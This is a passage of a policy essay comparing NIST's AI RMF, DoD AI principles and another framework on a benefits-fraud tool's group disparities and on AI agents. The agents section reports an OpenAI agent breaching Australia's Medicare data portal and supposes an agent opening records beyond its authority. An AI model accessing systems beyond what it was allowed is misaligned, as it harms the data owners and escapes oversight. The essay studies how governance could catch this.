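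Under the AI RMF, the agency would start work before the test. For the govern function, it would name the person who decides about disparities and set the largest gap it will tolerate. For map, the assessor would describe how a held payment affects a claimant. Measure would cover the false-positive rates for each group, and manage would cover the response. NIST's 2021 request listed avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring and accepting as ways to respond to a risk. The agency could avoid this risk by dropping the tool, or mitigate it by retraining the model. It could transfer some of the cost by making the vendor pay compensation, though claimants would still wait for their money. It could also accept the gap and record its reasons.

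The AI RMF is the most useful of the three for this problem. An agency that has mapped the whole process is more likely to notice that it could keep paying people while caseworkers check their claims, which would remove most of the harm without changing the model. A low fairness rating or an instruction to minimise bias would lead the agency to that solution less directly.

However, none of the three documents sets a limit on the gap, so an agency could follow any of them and still leave group B's rate at 13.4%. Only civil rights law or OMB's rules for high-impact AI might force a change.

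### Should the guidance be voluntary and unscored?

NIST argued for voluntary guidance in the same Federal Register notice. It said that there is no objective standard for ethical values and that defining trustworthiness in testable ways "remains a work in progress". It therefore proposed a catalogue of outcomes that organisations could use as they saw fit, instead of uniform requirements, partly to leave room for innovation.

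The benefits tool supports at least part of this argument. False positives matter most there, but missed cases may matter most in cancer screening, so a single scoring rule would be wrong for at least one of the two systems. A score also needs weights, and choosing them is an ethical judgment that the agency may not share or even notice.

Some of civil-society groups' objections to similar arrangements also apply to the AI RMF. Equinet's criticism of self-assessment under the EU's AI Act applies even more strongly here, because the AI RMF is voluntary and NIST does not check users' work. *When Machines Discriminate* raises concerns about secrecy, which also apply because an agency could work through all four functions without publishing group B's false-positive rate. The Federation of American Scientists' complaint about state leaders applies less strongly, because the manage function includes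 a decision on whether to go ahead.

GAO's survey gives the critics some support. The Defense Department had principles, tenets, a plan and a toolkit, yet four out of ten officials reported requirements that did not align. That is an argument for making assessments compulsory, as Parker wanted Congress to do with the AI RMF, but not much of one for scoring them. A compulsory assessment can produce a written decision that somebody has to defend instead of a score, and nobody may read the score from a voluntary one.

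### AI agents

All three documents predate the widespread use of AI agents, which act on their own and sometimes do things nobody asked for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

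Suppose the benefits agency replaces its tool with an agent that looks up claimants' incomes in other agencies' databases, and the agent opens records it has no authority to see. No component of the Framework obviously addresses this failure. The agent might still treat every group alike and explain each step clearly. Responsibility comes closest, since it covers the consequences of using AI, but an agency with a clear chain of command could earn a good rating on it and still have no way to stop the agent.

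The DoD principles handle the case better. The governable principle covers unintended behaviour such as a break-in, and the reliable principle requires security testing within a defined use. But an off switch only helps if somebody notices the problem, so the three officials who did not know about monitoring are a concern. One project in the department's January strategy would also develop agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

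Under the AI RMF, the agency would list unauthorised access as a possible harm to other organisations when it maps the system. In the measure function, it would test the agent's security and privacy protections, and in the manage function, it would prepare to shut the agent down and notify those affected. This is the fullest treatment of the three, but still general. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people on AI incidents, including those that result from a system's unintended actions. Its list of future work includes monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and clarifying responsibilities. Faster sharing might have shortened the three months before the Australian government found out.

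None of these assessments would have helped the Medicare portal's owner foresee the breach, because they are for organisations that build, buy or use an AI system, and this agent was OpenAI's. The owner had to depend on ordinary cybersecurity and on OpenAI to assess its own agent properly.
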